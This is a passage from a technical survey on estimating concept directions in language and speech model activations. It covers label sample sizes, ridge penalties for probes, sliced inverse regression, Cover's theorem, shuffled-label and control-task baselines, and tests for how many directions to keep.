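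They then estimated the speaker subspace from 1,172 speakers. With 40 dimensions, retention rose to 60.9% and leakage fell to 39.7%. Using 500 of HuBERT's 768 dimensions raised retention to 77.4% and cut leakage to 6.9%, but the error rate for phones inside the subspace fell from 89.0% to 30.2%, so the larger subspace contained much more than speaker identity. Removing a 700-dimensional subspace also damaged phone recognition, raising the error to 36.6%. A concept with an open-ended set of values, such as speaker identity, may not fit in a compact subspace, and a sample with few of those values can make the concept's subspace look smaller than it is.

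## Gathering enough labels and choosing the penalty

Forty speakers were too few to show all the ways voices differ in HuBERT's activations. Even a concept with only two values can have too few labels, because an activation has thousands of coordinates and each one adds noise to the estimated direction. A probe can classify new inputs well while its direction is still mostly noise, so good accuracy doesn't show that there are enough labels.

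### Why the direction lags behind the accuracy

Suppose an activation has 4,096 coordinates, as in Llama-2-7B, each with normal noise of variance 1 in both classes. The class means are 4 apart, so each lies two standard deviations from the midpoint. The best possible classifier is then right 97.7% of the time. Because the noise is equal in every direction, the pattern and the filter are the same, and the difference of means estimates both without bias.

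With n labels per class, each class average has an error variance of 1/n in every coordinate, and their difference has 2/n. Over 4,096 coordinates, the squared length of the error comes to about 8,192/n, while the true difference has a squared length of 16. Nearly all of the error is at right angles to the true difference, so the angle θ between the estimate and the truth satisfies

tan²θ ≈ 8192/(16n) = 512/n

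With 100 labels per class, the angle θ is 66 degrees. The class means are still 4 cos θ, or about 1.6, apart along the estimated direction, enough to classify 79% of new inputs correctly. With 2,000 labels per class, the angle is 27 degrees and the accuracy is close to its maximum.

| Labels per class | Difference of means: angle | Accuracy | Least-squares probe: angle | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
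| 100 | 66° | 79.0% | undetermined | – |
| 500 | 45° | 92.0% | undetermined | – |
| 2,000 | 27° | 96.3% | undetermined | – |
| 10,000 | 13° | 97.4% | 30° | 95.9% |
| 50,000 | 6° | 97.7% | 13° | 97.4% |

Once the angle is small, it shrinks like 1/√n, but the lost accuracy depends on the square of the angle and so shrinks like 1/n. Going from 10,000 to 50,000 labels per class more than halves the angle but adds less than 0.3 points of accuracy. Accuracy on the training inputs is even less informative about the angle. The direction that is 66 degrees off separates the 200 inputs it was fitted to almost perfectly, because along that direction each class average lies about five standard deviations from the midpoint.

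The least-squares probe needs more data because it also has to estimate the covariance of the activations. With 2,000 labels per class there are fewer inputs than coordinates, so infinitely many weight vectors fit the labels exactly. The difference of means has an advantage here that it may lose on real activations, where ignoring the covariance generally gives the pattern instead of the filter.

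A noisy direction can still be useful. *To Reason but Not to Stop* (2026) steers reasoning models that often fail to finish their answers after pruning, which removes some of their weights. One pruned model finished 34.2% of its answers without steering. With steering directions computed from 50 samples per class, 100 per class or the full set, it finished between 52.9% and 57.6%. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained probes to detect spam and dishonesty from one to ten positive examples. Adding hundreds or thousands of negative examples raised the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, by about 0.05 on average for their five best probes.

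Extra negatives make the difference of means more accurate only up to a point. With n₁ positives and n₀ negatives, the error variance per coordinate is 1/n₁ + 1/n₀, so adding unlimited negatives to a balanced set can at most halve it. In the example above, the direction from ten positives and unlimited negatives would still be 79 degrees off. Neither experiment tested whether the direction was right.

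### The ratio of coordinates to labels

For sliced inverse regression (SIR), Lin and colleagues proved that what matters is the ratio of p, the number of coordinates, to n, now the total number of inputs. SIR is consistent, meaning that its error vanishes in the limit, if p/n goes to zero. Besides a fixed number of directions whose signal doesn't fade as p grows, they assume:

- **Linearity and coverage**, as defined earlier.
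- **Bounded variances.** The activations have light tails, and every eigenvalue of their covariance lies between two positive constants that don't depend on p.
- **A stable curve.** The inverse regression curve has a finite fourth moment, and the variation of the curve within slices shrinks as the number of slices grows.

Under these assumptions, with H slices, the error in the covariance of the slice means is at most of order

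H^(−ϑ) + H²p/n + √(H²p/n)

where ϑ is a positive number that describes how smooth the curve is. The first term is the detail lost by slicing, and the other two are noise.

They proved the converse in a narrower setting, with independent standard normal coordinates and a label that depends on a single direction. If p/n tends to a positive number, the expected angle between SIR's estimate and the true direction stays above a positive constant, however large n is. SIR fails here even though it doesn't have to estimate a covariance matrix. In simulations with a linear relationship and ten slices, the average angle settled at a positive value for each fixed p/n from 0.1 to 4.

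Because p is fixed for a given model, collecting more labels lowers the ratio of p to the number of labels. Under the theorem, a sample size that is large enough for one model may be too small for another, since an activation twice as wide needs about twice as many labels. The ratio is about 0.5 for the Llama-2-7B birth-year data.

An inconsistent estimate can still have a nonzero component along the true direction. *Sparse Sliced Inverse Regression Via Lasso* (2016) shows that it does if n times the signal strength exceeds p^α for some α above 1/2, where n is the number of labels and p is the number of coordinates. The number of labels can then grow more slowly than the number of coordinates. An estimate that is 66 degrees off has such a component, since a random direction would be about 90 degrees off.

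More elaborate estimators have a similar limit. In *Exact Dynamics and Finite-Sample Trajectory Recovery of Linear Recursive Feature Machines*, Cheng, Kiani and colleagues (2026) study a linear version of the recursive feature machine. They prove that, when inputs have equal variance in every direction, its error is of order √(p/n) once n exceeds a constant multiple of p, and that reusing the same data every round doesn't make the error accumulate. Their result doesn't cover the kernel version that researchers have used to extract concept vectors from a few hundred examples.

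One way around the limit is to assume sparsity. Lin and colleagues first keep only the coordinates whose averages differ most between slices, then run SIR on those. This works when the directions and the covariance matrix are sparse, which is plausible for genes but less so for a language model's activations, where a concept usually spreads over many coordinates.

### When fewer labels are enough

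Real activations vary much more along some directions than others, which can reduce the number of labels needed. With n labels per class, the squared error of the difference of means is 2/n times the total variance of the activations within a class. Effective dimension is commonly measured as this total variance divided by the largest variance along any direction. It is 4,096 if all 4,096 dimensions have equal variance, but only 8.9 if the k-th principal component has variance 1/k.

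If the class means are again 4 apart along the first component, 100 labels per class now bring the difference of means within about 6 degrees of the true direction, instead of 66. But the benefit depends on where the concept lies. If the classes are again four standard deviations apart but differ only along the 1,000th component, where the variance is 0.001, the distance between their means is just 0.126, and noise from the higher-variance components leaves the estimate 73 degrees off. The best possible accuracy is 97.7% in both cases.

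Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, measured how many pairs of inputs a mean difference needs before it stabilizes, using layer 13 of Llama-2-7B-Chat and 36 datasets about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Each pair joined one question to two answers, one that matched the behaviour and one that didn't. Braun computed a reference direction from 500 pairs, then compared it with directions computed from repeatedly drawn smaller subsets of those pairs. For most datasets, the cosine with the reference exceeded 0.9 at 100 pairs and 0.95 at 150.

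The subsets overlap with the reference, which inflates the cosine. Corrected for this, a cosine of 0.95 at 150 pairs corresponds to an angle of about 22 degrees from the direction that unlimited pairs would give. The equal-variance example with 150 labels per class gives 62 degrees. Unequal variances probably explain part of the gap, and pairing explains another part, because subtracting two activations for the same question cancels much of their shared variation. Convergence was faster on datasets for behaviours that Braun could steer more reliably. The pairs for those behaviours also gave more consistent differences.

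### What a ridge penalty does to each component

A linear probe has to estimate weights along low-variance directions as well as high-variance ones, and without a penalty it does this badly. Ridge regression, the usual remedy, adds λ times the squared length of the weight vector to the sum of squared prediction errors. Emneby and colleagues work out its effect on each principal component separately.

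Centre the activations and the label, and write z_j for the coordinate of input j along one component and f_j for its label. Different components don't correlate in the sample, so the total loss splits into a separate problem for each component:

minimise Σ(w z_j − f_j)² + λw²

Setting the derivative to zero gives w(Σz_j² + λ) = Σz_j f_j. Dividing both sums by n, the number of inputs, gives

w = covariance / (variance + λ/n)

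where the covariance is between the component and the label, and the variance is that of the component. Without a penalty, the weight is just the covariance divided by the variance.

Now take a component that has nothing to do with the label. Its covariance in a finite sample isn't exactly zero, but typically about σ_z σ_f/√n, where σ_z and σ_f are the standard deviations of the component and the label. Dividing by σ_z² gives a typical weight of

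σ_f / (σ_z √n)

This grows without limit as the component gets quieter. Ridge keeps the divisor at λ/n or above, so the weight on a very quiet component shrinks towards zero instead.

Suppose a probe is trained on 8,000 inputs with a label of variance 1. A loud component has variance 1 and a real covariance of 0.3 with the label, while a quiet component has variance 0.0001 and no relation to the label. Without a penalty, the loud component gets a weight of 0.3 and the quiet one a typical weight of 1.12. With λ = 10,000, so that λ/n = 1.25, the weights become 0.133 and 0.00009.

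The unpenalised probe would still predict well, because the quiet component varies so little that its large weight adds only 1/8,000 of the label's variance to the prediction error on new inputs. A hundred such components would add 1.25%, but the noise in their weights would turn the probe more than 88 degrees away from the loud component.

A penalty also changes what the probe estimates. As λ grows, the variance in the divisor stops mattering and the weights become proportional to the covariances alone, which for two classes means they point along the difference of means. The ridge penalty therefore moves a probe from the filter towards the pattern, much as γ does in continuum regression. A more heavily penalised direction might work better in an intervention because it contains less noise or because it is closer to the pattern.

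### Penalised probes in a toy transformer and Llama-2-7B

Emneby and colleagues tested both effects. Their first network is a four-layer transformer with 64 coordinates, trained on sequences from a hidden Markov model with three states and three symbols. Such a model moves at random between hidden states and emits a symbol at each step. The best way to predict the next symbol is to track the belief state, which is the probability of each hidden state given the symbols so far. The three probabilities sum to one, so belief states lie in a triangle, and a probe for them defines a plane in activation space.

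This network is a useful test because Emneby and colleagues could compute the correct output for every belief state and could list every sequence of up to eight symbols, which left no sampling noise. To intervene, they moved the activation within the probe's plane until the probe predicted a chosen belief, then compared the network's next-symbol probabilities with the correct ones for that belief.

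The second network is Llama-2-7B with the birth-year prompts. The experiments on both networks compare unpenalised and ridge probes with distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns its directions from the effects of interventions. The ridge penalty is the one with the lowest intervention loss among about a dozen tried. The losses are mean squared errors. For Llama-2-7B, the probe loss is in units of the label's variance and the intervention loss is in squared decades.

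| Network | Method | Probe loss | Intervention loss | Variance along direction | Angle to DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy transformer | Unpenalised | 0.000095 | 0.214 | 0.00000001 | 89.8° |
| | Ridge, λ = 0.1 | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 5.1 | 28.9° |
| | DAS | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 9.7 | 0° |
| Llama-2-7B | Unpenalised | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.021 | 84.7° |
| | Ridge, λ = 10,000 | 0.251 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 26.3° |
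| | DAS | 0.689 | 6.4 | 8.3 | 0° |

In both networks, the unpenalised probe predicts best on its training data but has almost no effect in interventions. The ridge probe predicts less well but works nearly as well as DAS in interventions. Its weights were fitted for prediction alone, and intervention results were used only to choose the penalty. As the penalty grew in Llama-2-7B, the probe turned steadily from the unpenalised direction towards the DAS direction, then away again when the penalty became too large. In the toy transformer, the intervention loss also rose again beyond the best penalty, but the angle to DAS did not.

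Sampling noise explains much of the Llama-2-7B result. When Emneby and colleagues estimated the principal components on half of the prompts and their covariances with birth year on the other half, 3,976 of the 4,096 covariances were within three standard errors of zero. The unpenalised probe also did much worse on names left out of the fit than on names in it, while the ridge probe's loss rose only from 0.27 to 0.28.

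The toy transformer is harder to explain because its data contain no sampling noise. On held-out sequences, the unpenalised probe's loss was 0.00043, about a tenth of the ridge probe's 0.0049, but its direction had no effect in interventions. Choosing the penalty by held-out loss would therefore have favoured the unpenalised probe's direction.

One principal component, with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸, held 91.5% of the unpenalised probe's squared weight. Variation that small is probably rounding error. The activations came from the final layer normalisation, which leaves one direction along which they cannot vary, so a researcher could have removed that direction before fitting. But that direction doesn't explain everything. Emneby and colleagues restricted DAS to the span of the seven components with the largest weights, which held over 99.9% of the squared weight, and found no direction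 that affected the output. A similar search over the 100 components with the largest weights in Llama-2-7B, which held 34.8% of the squared weight, also found none.

An interchange can only move the activation a short way along a direction in which activations vary little, which explains some of the failure. In Llama-2-7B, a typical interchange along the ridge direction moves the activation about 14 times as far as one along the unpenalised direction. Still, the best direction isn't simply the one with the most variance. The ridge probe gives little weight to the first principal component, whose variance of 25,570 is about 6,700 times that of the ridge direction.

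Emneby and colleagues recommend choosing the penalty by intervention loss. They acknowledge several limits:

- Even the best ridge direction gives only partial control, since it roughly halves the loss in Llama-2-7B.
- They tested one language model.
- Their theory covers regression on continuous labels, while most probes are logistic classifiers.
- They prove that unpenalised probes tend to load on quiet, spurious directions, but not that ridge probes find the directions the network uses.

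They also fitted the probes, chose the penalty and measured the final intervention loss on the same prompts, and they chose layer 8 because interventions worked best there. Because they tried only a dozen penalties, this selection probably didn't create the effect, but it may have made the ridge result look slightly better than it would on new prompts. They don't report which penalty they would have chosen for Llama-2-7B using held-out prediction. If it had been nearly the same one, an ordinary validation set would have been enough for that model.

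In *RAPTOR*, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) choose the penalty for logistic probes by validation accuracy. They argue that some penalty is needed because labelled activations are often nearly separable. If a hyperplane separates the classes perfectly, an unpenalised logistic probe can always reach a lower loss with larger weights, so no finite solution exists. Across six language models and six datasets, tuning the penalty gave an average accuracy of 86.6% at the best layer, about 3 points above a fixed penalty and 4 above the difference of means.

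### Reading agreement between repeated estimates

Researchers don't know the true direction, so they usually estimate it several times and compare the results. Gao and colleagues repeatedly dropped a random 20% of the training data and refitted the probes. The median cosine between the resulting directions, averaged over layers, was 0.90 with a tuned penalty and 0.81 with a fixed one. The difference-of-means direction was more stable than either probe's.

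Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, found a larger contrast. They took activations from the reasoning that a model writes before its answer and inserted them into a run where the model had to answer immediately. The label was whether the model then answered correctly. They trained 150 penalised logistic probes, each five times, leaving out a different fifth of the questions each time. For each probe, they measured the cosine between the two least similar of its five versions. The median was 0.82 in one model and 0.84 in the other, compared with 0.99 for the mean differences.

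These cosines look more reassuring than they should, because the estimates share most of their data. Suppose two differences of means have a fraction s of their inputs in common, and let R be the squared cosine between either one and the true direction. The expected cosine between them is then about

s + (1 − s)R

Any two of the five versions share three quarters of their questions, so pure noise would give a cosine of 0.75 between them. Cosines of 0.82 and 0.84 correspond to directions that are 50 to 60 degrees off, while 0.99 corresponds to about 12 degrees. These angles are rough because probe weights aren't averages and typical pairs agree better than the worst ones. In Gao and colleagues' test, two runs share about 80% of their inputs, so pure noise in a difference of means would give about 0.8.

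Without shared data, s is zero and R equals the cosine. Gao and colleagues derive the same relation for penalised logistic probes when the activations have equal variance in every direction. Comparing two estimates from separate halves of the data therefore shows how far each is from the truth, at least when there is no bias.

Noise in the probes can also look like structure in the concept. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Single Concept Vector*, trained 1,000 logistic probes for each of 16 concepts, such as "bird" and "town". Each probe used 2,000 texts drawn from a pool of 10,000. Cosines between probes for the same concept were mostly between 0.8 and 0.9. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a concept may occupy a subspace, and describe it with a normal distribution fitted to the probes' weights.

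But sampling noise would produce such a spread even if the concept had only one direction. For a given population of texts, the penalised logistic loss has a single minimum, so the spread shrinks towards zero as each probe gets more data, whatever the concept's true dimension. The steering results fit this explanation. On a scale of joyfulness, movie reviews scored at most 2.98 when steered with the average of vectors drawn from near the centre of the distribution, and 3.02 with one probe trained on all the data.

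### When only one class gets more examples

Concept activation vectors, a popular tool for image classifiers, come from a linear classifier that separates examples of a concept from random inputs. Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, studied how much these vectors change when a researcher draws a new random set. For penalised logistic regression, they proved under mild conditions that the variance falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random inputs, and they proved similar results for other classifiers and for the difference of means. Their experiments with images, tables, text and image-text combinations were consistent with these results. On tabular data, the difference of means was the most stable method for a given amount of computation.

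Their theorem holds the concept examples fixed, so its variance leaves out the error from having few of them. A typical concept in one widely used image collection has about 50 examples. In the 4,096-coordinate case, using the same 50 examples of one class and unlimited examples of the other would give the same direction on every run, but that direction would be 66 degrees off.

Researchers often use these vectors to compute a score. The score is the share of a class's images for which a small push along the vector raises the network's output for that class. Wenkmann and Garreau found that the variance of this score often stops falling as N grows. They attribute this to images that the push barely affects, where tiny changes in the vector can flip the sign of the effect. They recommend averaging the score over several runs with moderate N, but using all the random inputs in a single run if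 the goal is a stable direction.

### A procedure for sample size and penalty

1. **Count independent inputs.** Most tasks in Mehrafarin and Konstas's study had 250 questions with well over 100 activations each. Activations from the same piece of reasoning are strongly correlated, so the effective sample size can be much closer to the number of questions. Any split of the data should keep such groups together.

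2. **Inspect the variances.** Compute the principal components, remove directions along which the activations vary only through rounding error, and look for a few very loud ones. If the concept is quiet compared with these, the difference of means will need many more labels.

3. **Compare separate halves.** Fit the direction on each half and compute the cosine c. For a difference of means with m labels per class in each half, K = m(1/c − 1) estimates how noisy the problem is, and N labels per class should give an angle with tan²θ = K/N. If halves of 1,000 labels per class have a cosine of 0.66, K is about 515. The full 2,000 labels per class then give an angle of 27 degrees, and reaching 10 degrees would take about 16,600. If c is close to zero, the estimate of K is too uncertain to use.

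4. **Compare with neighbouring concepts.** *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) splits ten speakers into two groups to estimate emotion directions in a speech model. The two directions for "happy" had a cosine of 0.60, but "happy" in one group and "surprise" in the other had 0.59. A cosine of 0.60 would be impressive for random directions in a large space, but here it hardly distinguishes one emotion from another.

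5. **Try a wide range of penalties.** In the ridge formula, λ/n should range from well below the variance of the quiet components to well above that of the components likely to carry the concept. Some software penalises the average error instead of the sum, so its λ corresponds to λ/n here. Rescaling the coordinates changes the effect of the penalty as well, so a report should state both.

6. **Match the selection rule to the claim.** For a detector, choose the penalty by accuracy on held-out groups. For a claim about what the network uses, choose it by intervention loss on one set of prompts and report the loss on another. Agreement between halves shouldn't decide the penalty, because a heavy penalty can make both halves agree on the same biased direction.

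7. **Check how far the direction turns.** Measure the angles between the directions for all penalties whose held-out loss is nearly as good as the best. If they differ by 40 degrees, the predictions leave the direction uncertain by about that much, even if the estimate at each penalty is stable.

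## Ruling out chance and deciding how many directions to keep

A direction that stays nearly the same as the penalty changes may still come from labels unrelated to the activations. With thousands of coordinates and a few thousand inputs, almost any set of labels produces a direction that looks convincing on the inputs used to find it.

### A perfect fit to random labels

Suppose a coin toss decides which of 2,000 inputs are labeled as having a concept, and each class gets 1,000 inputs. If the activations have 4,096 independent coordinates with variance 1, the difference of means is pure noise. Yet along that direction the class averages lie 2.9 standard deviations apart, and a cut halfway between them classifies 92% of the same 2,000 inputs correctly. A histogram would show two clear humps.

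A linear probe can do better and get all 2,000 right. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, counted how many of the 2^N ways of splitting N points into two classes a flat boundary can achieve. The points must be in general position, which means that no d of them are linearly dependent in d dimensions. For boundaries through the origin, the number is

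C(N, d) = 2 × [the sum of the binomial coefficients (N−1 choose k) for k = 0 to d − 1]

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short proof. Add one point to N points that a boundary already separates. The new point can always join at least one class. It can join either class exactly when some separating boundary passes through it, because a tiny shift then puts it on either side. Forcing the boundary through a given point uses up one dimension, so this happens for C(N, d − 1) of the labellings. Therefore

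C(N + 1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d − 1)

and repeating this step gives the sum. A probe with a constant term counts as having one extra dimension. In a plane, for example, four points have 16 labellings, and a line can separate 14 of them. If the points are the corners of a square, the two exceptions put diagonally opposite corners in the same class.

Dividing the number of separable labellings by 2^N gives the chance that a random labelling is separable. For a probe with 4,096 coordinates and a constant term, this equals the chance of getting at most 4,096 heads in N − 1 coin tosses. The chance is 100% for 2,000 inputs, 98.5% for 8,000 (the size of the Llama-2-7B birth-year data), exactly 50% for 8,194 and about 1% for 8,400. Cover therefore put the capacity of such a classifier at two points per adjustable weight.

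Fitting random labels perfectly also does little to determine how new inputs are classified. Cover called a new point ambiguous if two boundaries that both fit the training data put it in different classes. By Cover's formula, almost every new point is ambiguous in high dimensions until the number of training points passes twice the number of dimensions, and half are still ambiguous at three times. Real concepts can leave fewer new points ambiguous because their classes cluster, which Cover's calculation doesn't account for.

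Continuous labels have a similar problem. An unregularised least-squares probe fitted to randomly shuffled birth years would explain about 51% of their variance on the same 8,000 names, because the expected share is the number of weights divided by the number of names (4,096 / 8,000).

### Held-out inputs and shuffled labels

Testing the probe on new inputs exposes this kind of overfitting, because a probe trained on coin-toss labels will be right about half the time. Scores still vary by chance, and with 500 balanced test inputs, 95% of useless probes score between 45.6% and 54.4%. A researcher who tests useless probes on 32 layers and reports the best score would get 54.6% on average if the layers' scores were independent. Choosing the layer on one set of inputs and reporting accuracy on another removes this bias.

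A permutation test estimates the scores chance would produce by simulation rather than from a formula. The researcher shuffles the labels among the inputs, repeats the whole extraction (including the choice of layer and penalty), and records the score. If b out of B shuffles score at least as high as the real labels, the p-value is (b + 1)/(B + 1). The smallest possible p-value is therefore about 0.09 with 10 shuffles and 0.001 with 999.

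A few shuffles are enough for a rough baseline. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) averages ten of them and, for numeric labels, reports

1 − (error with real labels) / (error with shuffled labels)

A value of 0 means the probe does no better than on shuffled labels, and 1 means it makes no errors.

Shuffling all the labels breaks every link between labels and activations, so a probe that beats shuffled labels shows only that some link exists. Mehrafarin and Konstas used probes to predict whether inserting an activation from a chain of reasoning would lead the model to the right answer. Activations from early in the chain succeeded more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. They therefore added a control that shuffled labels only among activations at the same position, which keeps each position's success rate. All 50 probes at their main layers still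 beat this control, by an average of 0.284 in area under the ROC curve for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so position can't explain all of the probes' success.

If a label applies to a whole group, such as all recordings of one speaker, the shuffle should move labels between groups. Shuffling the labels of individual recordings would give one speaker a mixture of labels, and the null results would understate how well the method can do by chance.

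### Control tasks

Both checks can fail on language data because the same words appear in the training and test sentences. A probe can memorize that "dog" is a noun and "run" is a verb, then score well on new sentences without finding any direction that nouns share.

Hewitt and Liang (2019) designed a test for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 parts of speech, matching the frequencies of the real ones, and kept that label for every occurrence of the word. A probe could learn this control task only by memorising each word's label, which would also help it on new sentences containing those words. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

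They trained probes on the first contextual layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018, using about 40,000 sentences. A linear probe identified real parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy and randomly assigned ones with 71.2%, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The extra 0.1 points on the real task may therefore reflect a more flexible probe rather than anything about ELMo. Shrinking the hidden layer raised selectivity to 16.6 points with almost no loss of accuracy, but dropout, then the most popular way of limiting a probe, did not help.

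Low selectivity doesn't show that a concept is absent. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, studied 25 language models and found a selectivity of 0.4 to 0.6 for inflection, such as tense or number, in most languages. For lemmas (dictionary forms, such as "walk" for "walked"), selectivity was close to zero, although linear accuracy in early layers was 0.8 to 1.0. They conclude that lemma retrieval relies on memorisation. But a word nearly always has the same lemma, so the real task is itself mostly a lookup by word. A network could represent every lemma perfectly and still have a selectivity near zero.

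*Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises a more general objection, questioning the assumption that accuracy on random labels is due entirely to the probe. An activation that identifies the word already contains all the information needed to solve the control task. The paper's own method scored 74.48% on randomly assigned parts of speech, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. By selectivity, it would have been the worst probe in the comparison, which contradicted the paper's other tests.

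A simpler check is to put different words in the training and test sets. Memorising words then doesn't help, so success requires something the words share.

### Why an untrained network can pass

Another baseline repeats the extraction on a network with random weights. Hewitt and Liang compared ELMo's two contextual layers with an untrained contextual layer placed on top of ELMo's word vectors. The table gives the linear probe's results in percent, with selectivity in points.

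| Activations | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained contextual layer | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

The second layer beats the untrained one by only 0.3 points, so accuracy alone would suggest that training the contextual layers added almost nothing. But the word vectors had been trained, so the experiment doesn't show how well an entirely random network would do.

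Cover's theorem explains why a linear probe could do well even on an entirely random network. Suppose the network gives each word a random vector with 4,096 coordinates. Whether a probe can separate the words then depends on how many different words there are, however many sentences they appear in. If the vocabulary has at most 4,097 words, every split of it into two groups can be separated perfectly by some linear probe, which also works on new sentences made from the same words. The groups could be nouns and verbs, or they could be assigned by coin toss. Mixing in the surrounding words makes this harder, but random layers often preserve enough information to identify the word.

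So high accuracy in a trained network doesn't show that training created a direction for the concept. The probe may have built the direction from features that identify individual words. The random network also shows that a probe can decode information the network doesn't use, since its later layers never learned to do anything with parts of speech.

The trained network may still have learned something. A probe on ELMo's second layer predicted real labels slightly better than a probe on the untrained layer but was worse at memorising arbitrary ones, so it probably relied less on word identity. Hewitt and Liang also describe Zhang and Bowman's earlier finding that trained networks clearly beat untrained ones when the probe had fewer training examples. This makes sense because a probe can learn a property that nouns share from a few of them, but it has to see every word to memorise each one's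 label.

Testing on new words should also widen the gap between the trained network and the untrained baseline. If the baseline's random word vectors are independent, a probe trained on some nouns can do no better than chance on others. An untrained network that builds word vectors from letters, as ELMo does, might still beat chance, because words ending in "-ed" could get similar vectors even before training. The baseline should therefore have the same architecture as the trained network and be tested on the same split.

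### Comparing subspaces from separate halves

Accuracy checks can miss errors in the direction itself, but the earlier comparison of separate halves can reveal them. Comparing several directions one by one can mislead, though. For example, one half might give the perpendicular unit vectors e1 and e2, and the other (e1 + e2)/√2 and (e1 − e2)/√2. Both pairs span the same plane, but every cosine between a vector in one pair and a vector in the other has absolute value 0.71.

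Principal angles avoid this. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. Each later angle is the smallest among directions perpendicular to those already chosen. If the columns of Q1 and Q2 are orthonormal bases for the two subspaces, the singular values of Q1'Q2 are the cosines of the principal angles. In the example, both angles are zero.

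The average squared cosine between two random d-dimensional subspaces of a p-dimensional space is d/p. For nine directions among 4,096, this is 0.002. But if noise confines both estimates to the same 40 high-variance directions, the average rises to 0.225. Refitting both halves of the data with shuffled labels gives the right baseline for that dataset.

Li's *Sliced Inverse Regression* measures agreement between two subspaces by the correlation between the scores they give the same inputs, which doesn't depend on the scale of the coordinates. This correlation can be high even when the angle between the subspaces is large. If one coordinate has variance 1 and another has variance 0.0001, and the two are uncorrelated, the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular but their scores have a correlation of 0.9998. Score correlation is enough for evaluating a detector, but supporting a claim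 about a direction in the network requires measuring the angles.

Li's simulations also show that a single average across directions can hide a poorly estimated one. With ten predictors, 400 observations, ten slices and the higher of two noise levels, the squared correlation with the true plane averaged 0.89 for the first estimated direction but only 0.55 for the second. Researchers should therefore report every angle rather than only an average.

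| Check | Error it catches | Error it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out inputs | Fitting noise in the sample | Memorising words that recur |
| Shuffled labels | Chance results, including those from trying many layers | A real association with something else, such as position |
| Control task | A probe that can memorise arbitrary labels | Shortcuts other than word identity |
| Untrained network | Crediting training for what the input and architecture already provide | A direction that training created but the network doesn't use |
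| Separate halves | A noisy direction | A bias that both halves share |

None of these checks catches confounded labels, because the confounding is a real pattern that recurs in every half of the data.

### How many directions to keep

We can use the same comparison with chance to decide how many directions to keep. If k directions are enough for SIR, the other p − k eigenvalues should be zero apart from sampling noise. Li showed that, when the activations are normally distributed and the number of inputs n is large, n times the sum of these eigenvalues follows a chi-square distribution with (p − k)(H − k − 1) degrees of freedom, where H is the number of slices.

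Take 400 inputs, ten coordinates and ten slices, and suppose that the eigenvalues are 0.40, 0.15 and eight small ones that sum to 0.12.

| Directions assumed sufficient | Statistic | 5% threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 268 | 113 | Reject |
| 1 | 108 | 93 | Reject |
| 2 | 48 | 74 | Stop and keep two |

Schott (1994), in *Determining the dimensionality in sliced inverse regression*, developed chi-square tests that require only elliptical symmetry. Nkiet (2007), in *Consistent estimation of the dimensionality in sliced inverse regression*, proved that estimates from most such sequences of tests are not consistent. For example, a test with a fixed 5% level keeps rejecting the correct number of directions about 5% of the time, however much data there is. The paper also proposed a penalised criterion that gives a consistent estimate.

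These approximations assume far more inputs than coordinates, so they are less reliable for language-model activations. With 8,000 inputs, 4,096 normally distributed coordinates and ten slices, SIR gives nine eigenvalues of about 0.51 each even when the labels are unrelated to the inputs. Anyone comparing these eigenvalues with zero would report nine strong directions. As noted earlier, SIR also isn't consistent at this ratio of coordinates to inputs.

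A permutation test takes its threshold from the data instead. To test whether k directions are enough, the researcher keeps each input's label with its scores on the first k directions, shuffles the remaining scores between inputs while keeping each input's set intact, and recomputes the trailing eigenvalues. If the real eigenvalues are larger than those from almost all the shuffles, another direction is needed. The R package dr runs 50 permutations by default, according to RDocumentation, which makes the smallest possible p-value about 0.02. The shuffle requires the remaining scores to be independent of the first k, but whitening only makes them uncorrelated. When activations lie along a curve, the test can add a direction that the label doesn't need.

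The size of an eigenvalue may also be a poor guide to which directions matter. *Subspace Ordering for Maximum Response Preservation in Sufficient Dimension Reduction* (Boonstra, Kim and Young, 2025) instead ranks directions by a t statistic for binary labels or an F statistic more generally, and reports that this usually improves both classification and the estimated subspace. But a t statistic compares class averages, so it would not detect either direction in the earlier example where the label is the sign of x1x2, because the class averages there are equal.

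### Choosing the number by prediction

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Agnostic and Uncertainty-Aware Dimensionality Reduction in Supervised Learning*, test prediction directly. Their method works with any extraction method and any predictor:

1. Choose a generous maximum number of directions, such as eight.
2. On part of the data, extract that many directions and train two predictors, one using only the first d directions and the other using all eight.
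3. Compare their errors on the rest of the data, and rotate the parts until each has served as the test set.
4. Starting from d = 0, test whether the smaller predictor is worse. If it is, add a direction and repeat. Otherwise stop.

If d directions are enough, the two predictors compared in step 3 become nearly identical, and so do their errors on the same inputs. The usual normal approximation for the comparison then no longer holds. Yu and colleagues solve this by evaluating the predictors on test sets that overlap only partly, by 80% in their simulations.

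With a 5% test, the chance of keeping too many directions is at most 5% in large samples. For squared error, the chance of keeping too few also has an upper bound, which shrinks as the sample or the increase in loss from omitting a direction grows. The loss also determines which directions are counted. Cross-entropy for categories gives the dimension of the central subspace, while squared error for a numeric label counts only the directions that affect the label's average.

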